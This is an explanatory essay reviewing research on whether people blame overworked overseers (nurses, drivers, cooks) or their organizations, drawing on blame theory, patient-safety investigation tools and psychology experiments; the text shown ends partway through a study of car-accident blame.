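# When people blame the organization instead of the overworked individual: evidence from medicine, air traffic control and AI oversight

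## Blame, responsibility and workloads that nobody could meet

Many people work as overseers, meaning that part of their job is to notice and stop harm that other people, machines or processes cause. A nurse watches for complications after surgery, an air traffic controller watches for aircraft on converging paths, and some office workers now review what AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) have done. When an overseer misses something and somebody gets hurt, people may blame the overseer, the organization that set the workload, or both. Psychologists have studied that choice in experiments, courts have had to make it, and health services have written procedures for it.

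In an invented case, a nurse works alone at night on a surgical ward with twelve patients. Each patient needs an hourly check that takes about seven minutes. The nurse does not get to one man's two o'clock check until ten to three. By then he has been bleeding internally for most of an hour, and he dies.

The person judging the case may be an investigator, a juror, a newspaper reader or a participant in a psychology experiment. If this judge hears only that a nurse was late with a check and a patient died, the nurse is the only one in the story to blame. The judge might blame the hospital instead after learning that the nurse was busy, that she had twelve patients, or that the hospital's own policy set a limit of six. Each of these is a cue, a fact that may change whom the judge blames, and there is no reason to assume that all cues are equally effective.

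### Cause, blame, liability and punishment

*Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) lists four things "responsible" can mean: having caused an outcome, having a duty, being capable of moral decisions at all, and deserving blame. Moral psychologists have mostly stopped using the word because of this ambiguity, but surveys still use it. HFMA, an American association of healthcare finance managers, reported a survey on who is most responsible for patient safety, in which 94% of respondents named doctors, nurses and other providers, 89% named hospital leaders and 85% named patients and their families. These answers are about duty and don't show whom the same people would blame for a particular death.

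Studies of overworked staff measure at least four different things. Causal responsibility is the broadest, since the late check, the roster and the bleeding all helped to cause the man's death. Moral blame is criticism of a person or group for their part in what happened. Legal liability is separate from both, because in many legal systems an employer must pay for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. A jury that makes the hospital pay may therefore have found only that the nurse was negligent and that the hospital employed her. Researchers also measure punishment, and Malle lists methods that range from recommending prison terms, fines or demotions to mixing hot chili powder into another person's drink.

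In a 2002 survey, many doctors seem to have seen understaffing as a cause of medical error without holding the hospital responsible. California Healthline's *Doctors, Public Disagree on Medical Error Causes, Solutions, Survey Finds* reports that 53% of doctors picked the nursing shortage from a list of possible causes, and 50% picked overworked, stressed or tired staff. Only 22% held the hospital or care facility responsible for an error, while 70% of those with experience of an error said that doctors bore "a lot" of responsibility. The questions may not have covered the same errors, so the gap between citing understaffing and blaming the hospital could be smaller than it looks.

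### Blame has no fixed total

When people have a choice, they don't treat blame as a fixed total in which whatever the nurse loses the hospital gains. Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues (2020), in *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, gave 144 people a story about an oil spill that closely followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. One company made the decisions about installing the rig, another installed it and a third owned it. Participants rated how much each was to blame, from 0 to 100. The averages were 79 for the company that decided, 61 for the installer and 46 for the owner, about 186 points in all. The same people then had to divide exactly 100% of the blame among the three, and they gave roughly 44%, 32% and 22%, which they could do without changing their minds about any of the companies.

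Some surveys give no option to people who think individuals and institutions are equally to blame. KFF (2002), a US health policy organization, asked whether mistakes by individual professionals or by the institutions where they work were the more important cause of preventable errors that do serious harm. People did name several parties when a survey allowed it. In the survey that California Healthline described, 81% of members of the public with experience of an error gave doctors a lot of responsibility, and 43% of the public held the hospital responsible. If both figures refer to the same respondents, at least 24% held both responsible.

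Experiments on workload are easy to misread because people can blame the hospital more without blaming the nurse less. Suppose one group reads only about the late check, and rates the nurse's blame at 70 and the hospital's at 40. A second group also reads that she had twelve patients. If the second group gives the nurse 50 and leaves the hospital at 40, they have partly excused her without shifting any blame to the hospital, perhaps because they put the death down to bad luck. If they leave her at 70 and raise the hospital to 75, they hold the hospital more responsible but don't excuse her at all. Both ratings could even rise, for instance if the story adds that the nurse and her manager had known for weeks that the ward was unsafe. Researchers can distinguish these results if participants rate the nurse and the hospital separately. If participants must instead divide a fixed amount of blame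 between them, the nurse's share drops whenever the hospital's rises, even if no participant thinks any better of her.

### The person approach and the system approach

Safety researchers have a related disagreement about how to explain accidents. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an essay in the medical journal BMJ, calls the two positions the person approach and the system approach. Someone who takes the person approach attributes an accident to the forgetfulness, inattention or carelessness of the individual nearest to it, and responds with retraining, discipline or another written procedure. Someone who takes the system approach assumes people make errors even in the best organizations, and asks what the working conditions were and why the defenses didn't stop the error.

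Reason separated active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by a person in direct contact with the patient or the machinery, and its effect is usually short-lived. AHRQ PSNet's *Systems Approach*, a US government primer, uses the more common name, active error. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, procedure writers and senior managers introduce, sometimes years before anything goes wrong. Reason's examples include understaffing, time pressure, fatigue and unreliable alarms. He argued that nearly every accident combines the two. He pictured an organization's defenses as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. On the surgical ward, the late check is the active failure and the one-nurse roster is a latent condition. If the man had no monitor to sound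 an alarm when his blood pressure fell, that would be another hole.

Reason thought the person approach survives because managers have an interest in separating a worker's mistake from the institution's responsibility, and because holding individuals responsible is legally more convenient, at least in Britain. He also wrote that "blaming individuals is emotionally more satisfying than targeting institutions." He offered no evidence for that last claim, but it is a testable prediction.

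Reason did not offer the system approach as a way of blaming the organization. He wrote that the decisions behind latent conditions may or may not be mistakes, and that the important question after an accident is how the defenses failed, not who blundered. A judge could accept everything he wrote about rosters and still think the hospital had done nothing wrong, for example because it had advertised for a second night nurse and nobody had applied.

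### Obligation, capacity and the impossible workload

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) argue in *A Theory of Blame* that when an event violates a norm, people look for a person or group who caused it. If they think the harm was unintentional, they assign blame only if they believe that person or group should have prevented it (obligation) and could have prevented it (capacity). Capacity means being able to foresee the harm and physically able to stop it, given the alternatives that were reasonably available. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that there is less direct evidence for obligation, because most experiments use characters whose duty is beyond question.

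The nurse's duty is also beyond question, so her defense has to rest on the old idea that people are excused for failing to do what they were unable to do. A workload is impossible when its duties exceed the available time, staff or tools, so that no competent person could carry out all of them. Twelve seven-minute checks every hour would take 84 minutes. The nurse can finish eight of them, and at least four patients have to wait, whoever is on duty. With eight patients, the checks would take 56 minutes. That workload would be very hard, but a competent nurse could manage it, at least until something else came up.

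The patient, however, died because one check was late, and the nurse could have done that check on time by leaving another patient's undone. A judge who looks only at that check will conclude that she could have done it, and may overlook that she could not have kept all twelve patients safe during that hour. The death makes this narrow view tempting because everyone now knows which patient needed her most, and because of outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same conduct more harshly when its result is worse. A defense based on workload therefore has to show both that the nurse could not have done everything and that her choice of what to leave was reasonable given what she knew at two o'clock.

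Fully clearing the nurse of blame would not prove that the hospital was at fault. Its managers had a duty to staff the ward, but a judge would still want to know whether they could have found another nurse, closed some beds or sent patients elsewhere.

### Six cues

The facts that might persuade a judge fall into six groups.

| Cue | What it is | On the surgical ward |
|---|---|---|
| Strain cue | Information that the overseer was tired, rushed or busy | The nurse was on her feet all night and exhausted. |
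| Load figure | A number that lets a judge compare the work with the time available | She had twelve patients, each due a seven-minute check every hour. |
| Broken staffing rule | A recognized limit or standard on workload that the organization exceeded | Hospital policy allowed at most six patients per nurse at night. |
| Named decision-maker | An identified manager or body that chose the workload | The director of nursing had cut the ward's second night post. |
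| No way out | Evidence that the overseer could not refuse the work, slow it down or get help | She phoned twice for another nurse, and the night manager had none to send. |
| Substitution test | The question whether another competent person in the same position would probably have failed too | Colleagues alone on the same ward had run just as late on other nights. |

Real cases usually mix several of these, so it is hard to tell which one persuaded people, but an experimenter can add them one at a time.

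A strain cue describes the nurse's state but not who or what caused it. A judge may sympathize with an exhausted nurse, or may reflect that hospital staff are always tired and most still do their checks. Exhaustion also doesn't show that the work was impossible, because duties that fit into the hour can still wear a person out. A load figure can show whether the work was possible, but only if the judge can interpret it. "Twelve patients" alone means little to someone who doesn't know whether the usual number is four or twenty. Adding the seven minutes lets the judge calculate whether the work fits into the hour.

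When a hospital has broken a staffing rule, someone judging the case can see that it did something wrong without calculating the nurse's workload. If blame starts from a violated norm, as Malle and colleagues hold, then the only visible violation in a story that doesn't mention the rule is the nurse's late check. Mentioning the staffing limit adds a second violation, by the hospital. But breaking the limit doesn't necessarily make the work impossible. With seven patients the hospital would exceed its own limit of six, and the checks would still take only 49 minutes an hour.

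Naming a decision-maker can help because most people see little of how an institution works. In *Blame Series Bonus*, an interview published by the journalist Andrew Aghapour, Malle and Aghapour discussed how Aghapour's anger at an airline over a canceled flight had faded into a sense of bad luck. Malle said that people use the same mental tools to judge institutions as individuals, but do not know who made the decision or who could have prevented the harm, whether the person at the counter, the pilot or the chief executive. Naming the director of nursing who cut a post gives people someone to put those questions to. The danger is that they then blame the director and look no further, which repeats the person approach at a higher level.

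Having no way out bears most directly on capacity, because it removes the alternatives that a judge would otherwise imagine for the nurse. It may also keep a load figure from counting against her. Malle and colleagues point out that knowing about a risk can create an obligation to take special care. A nurse who could see at ten in the evening that twelve patients were too many arguably had a duty to raise the alarm, and the more obviously impossible the work was, the worse her silence would have looked. She met that duty with her two phone calls, which also show that a manager knew about the danger hours before the man died.

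Hospitals in England already use a version of the substitution test. NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) is a set of questions for the rare cases in which a safety investigation raises concerns about one person's conduct. The first question is whether peers with similar experience and qualifications "would have acted in the same way" in that situation. If so, NHS England tells investigators to keep examining the system, and to pursue the individual only if they still suspect recklessness, willful neglect or malice. The idea goes back to Reason's work. NHS England's earlier guide for the same purpose, *A just culture guide*, replaced a decision tree that the National Patient Safety Agency had based on that work. The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), the British nursing regulator, explains in *Promote a just culture* that if a comparable colleague would have made the same decision, there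 are probably wider problems to deal with.

Under an impossible workload, though, a colleague who would not have "acted in the same way" might still have left patients unsafe. Another nurse might have started at the far end of the ward, reached the bleeding man in time and missed somebody else. To be fair to the nurse, the comparison has to cover the whole shift. Investigators also have to ask why the colleagues would have done the same. If every nurse on the ward habitually skips the two o'clock checks to get some rest, the answer to NHS England's question is yes, however many patients they have.

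## Experiments that describe the system behind an accident

Testing whether an account of the working conditions changes people's view of the person nearest to an accident requires giving the account to some participants and withholding it from others. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) wrote three hospital incidents and followed each with the findings of an investigation that had looked well beyond the staff involved. They varied how bad the outcome was for the patient, but all 212 participants received the findings, so there was no comparison group without them.

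### Three hospital incidents

Lea's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, contains the study and gives its scenarios in full. In the first, Doris Campbell, a confused 80-year-old, falls beside her hospital bed. A physiotherapist had noticed that she needed help to stand, but had to leave for an urgent case before telling the nurse. The nurse, who "had a lot to do", asked a healthcare assistant to arrange a falls sensor. The assistant wasn't comfortable fitting one and didn't want to trouble the busy nurse. In the second, a junior doctor, Dr A, forgets to tell the next shift about outstanding X-rays for a man who turns out to have a perforated bowel. In the third, a nurse picks up the wrong syringe and gives a woman far too much of a blood thinner.

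Each story had three possible endings. In Doris's story, she is dazed but unhurt, breaks her leg, or dies the next day from bleeding around her brain. Every participant read all three stories, one ending with little or no harm, one with severe harm and one with a death. Which story had which ending varied between participants. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible the staff were for causing the incident, how avoidable it was and how important it was to investigate. They could also choose up to five of eight recommendations for preventing a repeat.

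The study was about outcome bias, which psychologists had demonstrated long before with decisions whose risks were known in advance. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey, participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Participants learn whether the operation succeeded or failed, then judge the decision to operate. The result affects their judgment, even though they already know the odds and it gives them no new information about whether the decision was sensible.

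The outcome affected judgments of hospital staff too, though not by much. The average responsibility rating was 2.99 when the patient suffered little or no harm, 3.16 after severe harm and 3.25 after a death. Lea and colleagues estimated the difference between the first and last of these at 0.26 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.41. Participants' desire for an investigation rose more, from 4.09 to 4.73. Ratings of avoidability stayed at about 4 whatever the outcome, so participants seem to have held staff more responsible for a fatal fall than for a harmless one even though they didn't think it was easier to prevent.

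The effect is small, a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Lea and colleagues argue that it could still matter because the same bias can enter an investigation when managers decide whether to investigate, again when investigators decide who was responsible, and again when they write recommendations. Staff in England alone report two to three million incidents a year. Their argument is reasonable, but nobody in the study carried out an investigation, so we can only guess how much the small effects add up.

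The differences between groups were much bigger. The public rated the staff's responsibility at 3.67 on average, and healthcare staff rated it at 3.39. Patient safety experts with a clinical background gave 2.82, and experts without one, such as researchers, gave 2.66. The gap between the public and the experts was three to four times the effect of a death. The researchers could not assign people at random to be experts, so the cause of this gap is uncertain. Experts may know how to use a list of investigation findings when other people don't, or some may have gone into patient safety because they already disliked blaming individuals. There were also only 11 non-clinical experts. People who had been victims of an incident, or whose close relatives had, rated staff half a point higher than others did.

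### Who wanted to punish

Two of the eight recommendations for each incident counted as punitive. For Doris's fall, participants could recommend considering disciplinary action against the nurse, or a period of supervised practice for the assistant. For the forgotten X-rays, they could recommend suspending Dr A, or sending Dr A for training in organizing tasks. The label "punitive" is a little harsh, since supervised practice might be what an assistant who doesn't feel able to fit a sensor needs. The table gives the share of each group that chose at least one punitive recommendation.

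| Group | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (100 people) | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Healthcare staff (71) | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| Experts (41) | 15% | 12% | 24% |

Experts held staff less responsible than anyone else did, but a death moved them toward punishment as much as it did the hospital staff. Those percentages are based on small counts, with six experts choosing a punitive measure when there was little or no harm and ten after a death.

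Lea and colleagues also gave each person a recommendation score, which is the average value of the recommendations they chose. A punitive recommendation counts as −1, a weak one as 1, a medium one as 2 and a strong one as 3, where strength means how likely the measure is to improve safety. Suppose someone responds to Doris's fall by choosing disciplinary action against the nurse (−1), a reminder to put the brakes on beds (1), a checklist for confused patients (2) and new beds that brake automatically (3). Their score is (−1 + 1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 4 = 1.25. Without the disciplinary action, it would have been 6 ÷ 3 = 2.

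The score is an imperfect measure of punitiveness because it averages each person's recommendations, so a high-scoring one can offset a punitive one. A person who wants to discipline the nurse and buy the new beds scores (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1. A person who wants no punishment and chooses only the brake reminder and some extra training for junior doctors also scores 1. The average score was 2.04 after little or no harm and 1.96 after a death, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence that deaths make people more punitive comes from the number of punitive measures participants recommended, which was 42 of 808 recommendations after little or no harm and 67 of 851 after a death.

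### What participants learned about staffing

Workload did come up in the findings. The investigation of Doris's fall listed eight contributing factors, including "insufficient nursing staff on duty" on the day of her admission. The investigation of the forgotten X-rays found that Dr A had faced many distractions, and that an emergency had broken out just before handover, when Dr A would normally have written a list of things to pass on.

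The finding about Dr A is the better explanation because it connects the workload to the mistake. The emergency took up the time Dr A usually used to guard against forgetting. The finding about Doris's ward is vaguer. "Insufficient" is stronger than a strain cue such as the nurse having a lot to do, because it means there should have been more nurses. But participants got no load figure or staffing limit, and they didn't learn who had drawn up the roster or whether the nurse had asked for help, so they couldn't tell whether the workload was impossible or just unpleasant. They also read about the shortage in a list that included bed brakes nobody had applied, which sounds like something a person could have fixed quickly.

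None of the eight recommendations for the ward was to add nurses. A participant who thought understaffing was the main problem could choose beds, alerts, checklists, training or discipline, or could decline to recommend anything. The choices are therefore a poor guide to what participants thought of the staffing.

Because everyone received the findings, the study can't show what difference they made. Without them, the public's rating might have been 4.5 instead of 3.67, or it might have been the same. No one rated the hospital's responsibility, so the experts who held staff less responsible may have held the hospital more responsible, or may have thought that old, confused people sometimes fall whatever anyone does. The question was about being responsible "in causing the incident", so it is also unclear whether people were answering about cause or about blame.

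### The missing staffing experiment

Researchers could easily turn Doris's story into the needed experiment. One group would read the findings with the line about staffing removed. Other groups would read that the nurse had six patients, that the nurse had fourteen, or that the nurse had fourteen and this was more than the hospital's own rules allowed. Everyone would rate the nurse and the hospital separately.

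A search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found no experiment that varied nurse staffing or the number of patients per nurse and then had people rate both the nurse and the hospital. The search was a single query that did not cover mock-jury research or look for stories about hospital cost-cutting, so a suitable experiment may well exist. If there is none, the gap is odd, because nurses raise the subject. One nurse interviewed for *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, a study of how nurses reacted to the prosecution of a colleague, wondered what the staffing had been on the day of the error.

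Other researchers have varied factors related to staffing, such as the emphasis of a news story, the name a story gives an organization, or whether an employee was on duty. Their experiments can't replace the missing experiment on staffing, but they help predict its result.

### One patient's story or a national problem

Journalists can report a medical error as something that happened to one patient, which communication researchers call an episodic frame, or as a national problem, which they call a thematic frame. One might expect readers of the thematic version to think more about hospitals and less about bad doctors. Pang (2018) tested a similar idea on 245 University of Utah students in *Emotional reactions to news coverage of medical errors*.

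Each student read one of four articles that Pang had written in the style of the USA Today website. Two were about Carol Smith, a victim of a medical error. The other two left her out and used statistics and a quotation from the head of an advocacy organization. In each pair, Pang meant one article to provoke anger and the other to provoke fear. The anger versions stressed that doctors had gone unpunished and kept their licenses. The fear versions stressed that anybody could be the next victim, and the one without Smith also explained how breakdowns in communication lead to errors.

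Whether the article was about Carol Smith or national statistics made no significant difference to students' attitudes toward health workers who make errors, or to their support for punishing them. But students who read the anger versions rated these workers lower on qualities like honesty and reliability than students who read the fear versions did (2.68 against 2.94 on a five-point scale). They also showed more support for malpractice suits, license suspensions and fines (3.78 against 3.50). Support for remedies such as making hospitals develop systems to prevent errors was similarly high in every group.

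The thematic anger article gave national figures on doctors who had escaped punishment, so it was still about individuals. Such figures can show that thousands of nurses made the same error without explaining why they made it. The first result therefore doesn't show that readers ignore information about systems. Pang's sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect. She calculated that the experiment had only about a one in three chance of detecting a small one.

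Pang attributes the second result to anger, and her data are compatible with that. The articles meant to anger students did so, and angrier students favored punishment more. *Moral psychology biases toward individual, not systemic, representations* (2023), a commentary without new data, likewise gives the desire to punish as one of three reasons why people neglect systemic causes, along with seeing moral wrongs in individual terms and wanting to hold wrongdoers responsible. The desire to punish is close to the emotional satisfaction that Reason said people get from blaming individuals.

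But Pang's anger articles also gave readers a reason to favor punishment, because they said that doctors who made serious errors had kept practicing. Even a calm reader could conclude from this that licensing boards should be stricter. The fear articles are also a weak comparison, since in the first check they did not leave students significantly more afraid than the anger articles did. Angrier students also tended to support the remedies more, so anger did not turn them against individuals at the expense of reform. Students didn't rate how much any hospital was to blame, so we can't tell from this experiment whether anger at a nurse makes people more lenient toward her employer.

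### The same business under two descriptions

An experimenter who does ask about the hospital has to choose between phrases such as "the hospital" and "the people who run the hospital". In *The Morality of Organization vs. Organized Members*, Tang, Koval and colleagues found that this sort of choice affects the answers, even though the two phrases may refer to the same thing. In one experiment, some participants read that "Keller's Market is a catering company of three caterers", followed by the caterers' names. Others read that Pauline, Trevor and Jan were caterers who owned and operated Keller's Market. Both groups then read about the same disappointed customers.

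Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with several small businesses. Participants rated responsibility from 1 to 7, and the table shows the average ratings for cases where something went wrong.

| Business and harm | Responses | "Organization" wording | "Members" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caterer: processed ingredients, mishandled order | 213, about half of whom read of a success instead | 6.14 | 5.65 |
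| Delivery firm: charges that customers had not agreed to | 214 | 6.08 | 4.59 |
| Bakery: customers sick, nothing said about control | 377 with the next row | 5.17 | 4.83 |
| Bakery: customers sick, owners had complete control | see above | 5.21 | 5.31 |
| Poultry farm: salmonella outbreak | 356 | 6.11 | 5.58 |
| Restaurant or food charity: food not fully inspected | 742 | 5.86 | 5.61 |
| Caterer: faulty cold store | 184 | 5.81 | 5.15 |
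| Caterer: cold store faulty because of cost-cutting | 407 | 6.04 | 5.76 |

The organization wording produced the higher rating in every row but one. The effect is small in most of the larger experiments, and the largest effect, for the delivery firm, has a possible explanation other than wording. Participants saw a chart of the staff and read that Taylor and Amy set the company's direction while the others did the day-to-day work. The members version then referred to "Taylor, Amy, and the others". Participants may have given this group a lower rating for the overcharging because they sensibly judged that the others probably had no say in it.

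The experiments also have two statistical problems. In the restaurant and charity experiment, Tang and colleagues found no significant effect on responsibility among the first 400 participants, so they doubled the sample and then found one. They disclose this, but adding participants after looking at the results makes a false positive more likely. For the bakery, they report 377 responses, but their test statistics correspond to about 750.

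The researchers attribute the effect to perceived control, arguing that people think an organization can direct its staff and prevent trouble, while a few named individuals have less power over events. Participants did rate control and influence higher in the organization versions, and those who saw more control also assigned more responsibility. But the same people made both ratings within minutes of each other, so this is weak evidence that perceiving more control leads people to assign more responsibility.

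The bakery experiment was a better test because Tang and colleagues varied control directly. They told half the participants that the bakery (or, in the other wording, Pauline, Trevor and Jan) had complete control over the quality of the food and had deliberately skipped a check on a supplier to save money. Among these participants, the difference between the two wordings disappeared. But the added sentences also introduced a deliberate choice and a selfish motive, and either could have raised the blame for the three named people.

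The effect had other limits. When the caterer did well, the wording did not affect how much credit people gave it. The gap was about half as large among people who believed strongly in free will as among those who did not, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The wording affected punishment only in some cases. Participants gave the caterer with the faulty cold store almost the same consumer grade under either description, but when cost-cutting had caused the fault, they wanted heavier fines and penalties for the organization.

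None of these participants had to choose between a worker and an employer, because Pauline, Trevor and Jan are Keller's Market, and anyone who blames the company is blaming them. The nurse, however, doesn't own the hospital and didn't write its roster, and if the hospital is at fault, that may be a reason to excuse her. A wording that raises the hospital's rating could leave hers unchanged.

Older research doesn't fill this gap either. Tang and colleagues cite several studies in which people judged an organization more harshly than an individual for the same act. In one exception, people were more forgiving of an organization that broke a contract for a better offer. But someone who compares a company that pollutes a river with a man who does the same is not deciding whether to blame the company or its employee.

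The bakery result suggests that the choice of name may matter less in the hospital case if participants know who had control. Researchers can provide this information in a story about an overworked nurse by identifying who could have changed the staffing but chose not to.

### Drivers, cooks and their bosses

In *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents*, Zemba, Young and Morris (2006) had people rate an employee and an employer separately. In their first experiment, 325 residents of Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo, answered a postal questionnaire about a shipping company's driver who hit and injured someone while speeding. The company strictly prohibited speeding and cut the pay of employees who caused big accidents, but this driver habitually drove too fast. In different versions of the story, he was helping a friend move on a holiday, helping his supervisor move on a holiday, or working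 when the accident happened.

On a scale from 1 to 4, the company's responsibility averaged 1.78 in the first case, 1.99 in the second and 3.52 in the third. The driver's averaged 3.95, 3.91 and 3.98. Putting the driver on duty almost doubled the company's rating but did not lower his, although his was near the top of the scale and had plenty of room to fall.

Being at work connected the driver's accident to the company, but it gave him no excuse, because he could have driven more slowly on a working day just as he could on a holiday. A nursing shortage likewise connects a death to the hospital, but it excuses the nurse only if it kept her from doing what she should have done.

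The second experiment compared 56 students at Stanford University with 60 at Gakushuin University in Japan. A school cook forgot to put eggs in the refrigerator, and a pupil got food poisoning. In the version with a newly arrived principal, the Japanese students rated the school's responsibility at 3.84 out of 4 and the Americans at 2.94. Yet the Japanese students gave the cook 3.87, hardly less than the Americans' 3.94. (When Zemba and colleagues adjusted for the different ways in which people use rating scales, the Americans did hold the cook more responsible.)

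The students also rated the cause of the poisoning on a single scale from 1 (the cook's carelessness) to 4 (poor school management). The Japanese students averaged 2.25 and the Americans 1.57. The scale forced a trade-off between the two causes, just as dividing a fixed amount of blame does, so the higher Japanese average does not by itself show that the Japanese students largely excused the cook.

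Zemba and colleagues focused mainly on leaders. The new principal in their study had joined the school after the poisoning and could not have prevented it. American students rated this principal's responsibility at 1.29, close to the bottom of the scale, while Japanese students rated it at 2.16 and were more willing to cut the principal's salary. Similarly, in Kashiwa, the manager who took over the driver's department after the accident received a rating of about 1.5 when the driver had been off duty and 2.06 when he had been at work.

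Zemba and colleagues call this proxy logic. People first blame the organization and then pass some of the blame on to whoever represents it, perhaps because they can't shame or imprison an organization. In the school experiment, students who blamed the school tended to blame the new principal too, especially if they thought the principal was in a position to represent it. How much control they thought the principal had over the incident made no significant difference. In the Kashiwa study, the more responsible respondents held the new manager, the more they wanted him to apologize and to suffer financially. Their responsibility ratings had almost no relation to whether they thought he should improve safety training.

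For the third experiment, the researchers invented two lakeside factories whose waste was harmless separately but toxic when mixed. Years later, people living by the lake fell ill. Depending on the version of the story, the factories had always belonged to one company, had always belonged to two, or had belonged to two that had recently merged. The same executives had been in charge all along. Because the merger happened years after the pollution, it can't have made anyone more careless. American students rated the merged company's executives at 4.96 out of 10, not significantly different from the 5.93 they gave the executives of two separate companies. Japanese students gave 8.41 after a merger and 6.93 for separate companies. Asian Americans also rated the executives higher after a merger than without one, while European Americans rated them lower. This suggests that Japanese law and business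 practice don't fully explain the difference, although these groups were small.

The factory ratings are hard to reconcile with a theory that people are blamed only for harm they could have foreseen. Participants read that even the most advanced science of the time could not have predicted the mixture, but the American students gave the executives of the single company an average rating of 7.22. Some students may have meant that a company should compensate people it has made ill, regardless of who was at fault.

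Proxy blame also makes the effect of naming a decision-maker harder to interpret. If people blame the director of nursing once they learn that she cut the ward's second night post, they may be responding to her decision or blaming her as a proxy for the hospital. An experimenter could separate the two by telling another group that the director took up her job after the patient died. If that director attracted nearly as much blame, then naming someone would have given people a target without persuading them that anybody chose the workload. It also might not help the nurse at all, since the Japanese students who blamed the new principal still held the cook almost fully responsible.

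## Experiments on tiredness, pressure and inability as excuses

The speeding driver and the forgetful cook had no excuse, so it isn't surprising that people could blame the employers without blaming the driver or the cook any less. An overworked nurse has two possible excuses. She can say that she was exhausted, rushed or distracted, or that nobody could have done everything the shift required. Psychologists have tested both excuses, mostly in separate experiments, using stories about favors, door knobs and drowning swimmers.

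### Tired people who refuse a favor

Goldstein-Greenwood and Conway (2019), in *Fatigue compatibilism*, tested whether tiredness excuses bad behavior. They first checked whether people think tiredness affects behavior. In this study, 182 participants read about characters who could do a small kindness, such as giving a dollar to a young busker. Some characters were tired from a morning of swimming laps, from harrowing traffic or from working for long periods without refreshment. Others were rested, for example after a morning relaxing by the pool. Participants expected the tired characters to help less.

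The researchers then asked 111 people to judge tired and rested characters who had either done a favor, such as covering a coworker's shift, or refused to do it. Participants rated how moral the characters were and how much they deserved help in return. Characters who helped got much higher ratings than those who refused, but tiredness made no difference. In-Mind's *No Excuses! Lay Judges Reject Exhaustion*, the two researchers' summary of their work, gives average effect sizes of .72 for whether the character helped and .01 for tiredness. These are values of partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains, after setting aside what the other factors explain.

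A sample of 111 could miss a modest effect, but some of the other studies were larger. In one, 499 people judged characters whose exertions ranged from light laps to a triathlon, and whose favors ranged from a moment's help to a full day helping a neighbor. In another, 382 people judged characters who did something bad instead of failing to do something good, and in a third, 151 people watched videos. All three studies found the same result. In a study of 170 people, it held even among those who believed that willpower can run out, who had the most reason to make allowances.

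Goldstein-Greenwood and Conway suggest that people may judge character to predict what someone will do next, and that past conduct may be the best predictor, whether or not the person was tired. They also suggest that people don't accept tiredness as an excuse because accepting it would encourage others to exhaust themselves, or pretend to, before behaving badly. The second reason applies poorly to a nurse whose hospital sets her hours. She has little to gain from being exhausted at work, and excusing her would not tempt the hospital's other nurses to work longer shifts.

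There are other reasons to doubt that the result applies to the ward. The characters were deciding whether to do everyday favors. A tired person who walks past a busker still chooses not to give, but the nurse didn't choose to let her patient bleed. In Malle and colleagues' account of blame, obligation and capacity matter when harm is unintentional, so exhaustion is more likely to lessen her blame than that of someone who refuses a favor. None of the examples the researchers describe involved fatigue imposed by an employer. Participants also judged the characters' morality, and people can think well of a nurse and still blame her for a death. The studies give reason not to expect much from a strain cue, but they can't show how a jury would judge a nurse who made a fatal mistake on a double shift.

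### Rushed or distracted at work

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, a 2016 paper, reports experiments on how people reason about habits, including some about a mistake made at work. A man starts a new job and learns that his office doorknob sticks if he turns it counter-clockwise. He turns it that way anyway, and a coworker is stuck in the office all day until a handyman comes. Participants rated how much they blamed him, from 0 to 100. In the first of these experiments, the average was 69 if the doorknobs in his home turned clockwise and 48 if they turned counter-clockwise, which made the mistake look like habit.

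The researchers then added time pressure. In one version the man was late for a meeting and turned the knob at once, and in another he had arrived early and hesitated first. The 40 people who judged him did not blame him significantly less when he was rushing. A separate group of 41 predicted which way he would turn the knob. If he had the wrong habit, they thought hurrying made the mistake much more likely. As with tiredness, people expected time pressure to cause mistakes but did not treat it as an excuse.

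This is a poor test of pressure that an employer creates, because the man was late and participants may have thought that was his own fault. A man who stops to think and still turns the knob the wrong way is also puzzling, and the researchers suggest that participants may have put his mistake down to habit as well.

Distraction did make a difference. In the next experiment, 41 people read that the man was thinking hard about a meeting with his boss, or that he was focused and free of distracting thoughts. They gave him an average of 39 when he was preoccupied and 49 when he was focused. So it's too strong to say that strain never excuses anyone. But no version left out his state of mind, so participants may have been hard on the focused man because he got it wrong with nothing else to think about. Each participant also read all the versions, which makes the difference between them more obvious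 than it would be to someone judging a real accident, who usually gets only one.

When the researchers asked participants to explain their judgments, many said, without being asked about the company, that it was partly to blame for not making sure its doors worked. The company was easy to blame in this story because someone had warned the man about the knob, so somebody at the company presumably knew it was faulty. Participants didn't rate the company, though, so it isn't clear whether those who blamed it were also the ones who judged the man more leniently.

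### Overlooking a stranger's circumstances

The researchers in those experiments wrote the strain into the story, so participants could hardly miss it. Outside the laboratory, people judging someone else may never think about the strain that person was under. The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character and neglect their situation. Flick and Schweitzer (2021), in *Influence of the Fundamental Attribution Error on Perceptions of Blame and Negligence*, looked for this error in judgments about car accidents.

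In the first study, 360 people considered an imaginary driving accident in favorable or unfavorable circumstances. The driver was the participant in half the versions and a stranger in the other half. Participants who imagined themselves driving blamed the situation more when the circumstances were unfavorable. When the driver was a stranger, the circumstances made no significant difference to how much participants blamed the situation.

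They also rated how far the driver's own qualities were to blame, and neither the circumstances nor the identity of the driver significantly affected these ratings. Even people who blamed the situation for their own accident did not blame their own qualities any less.

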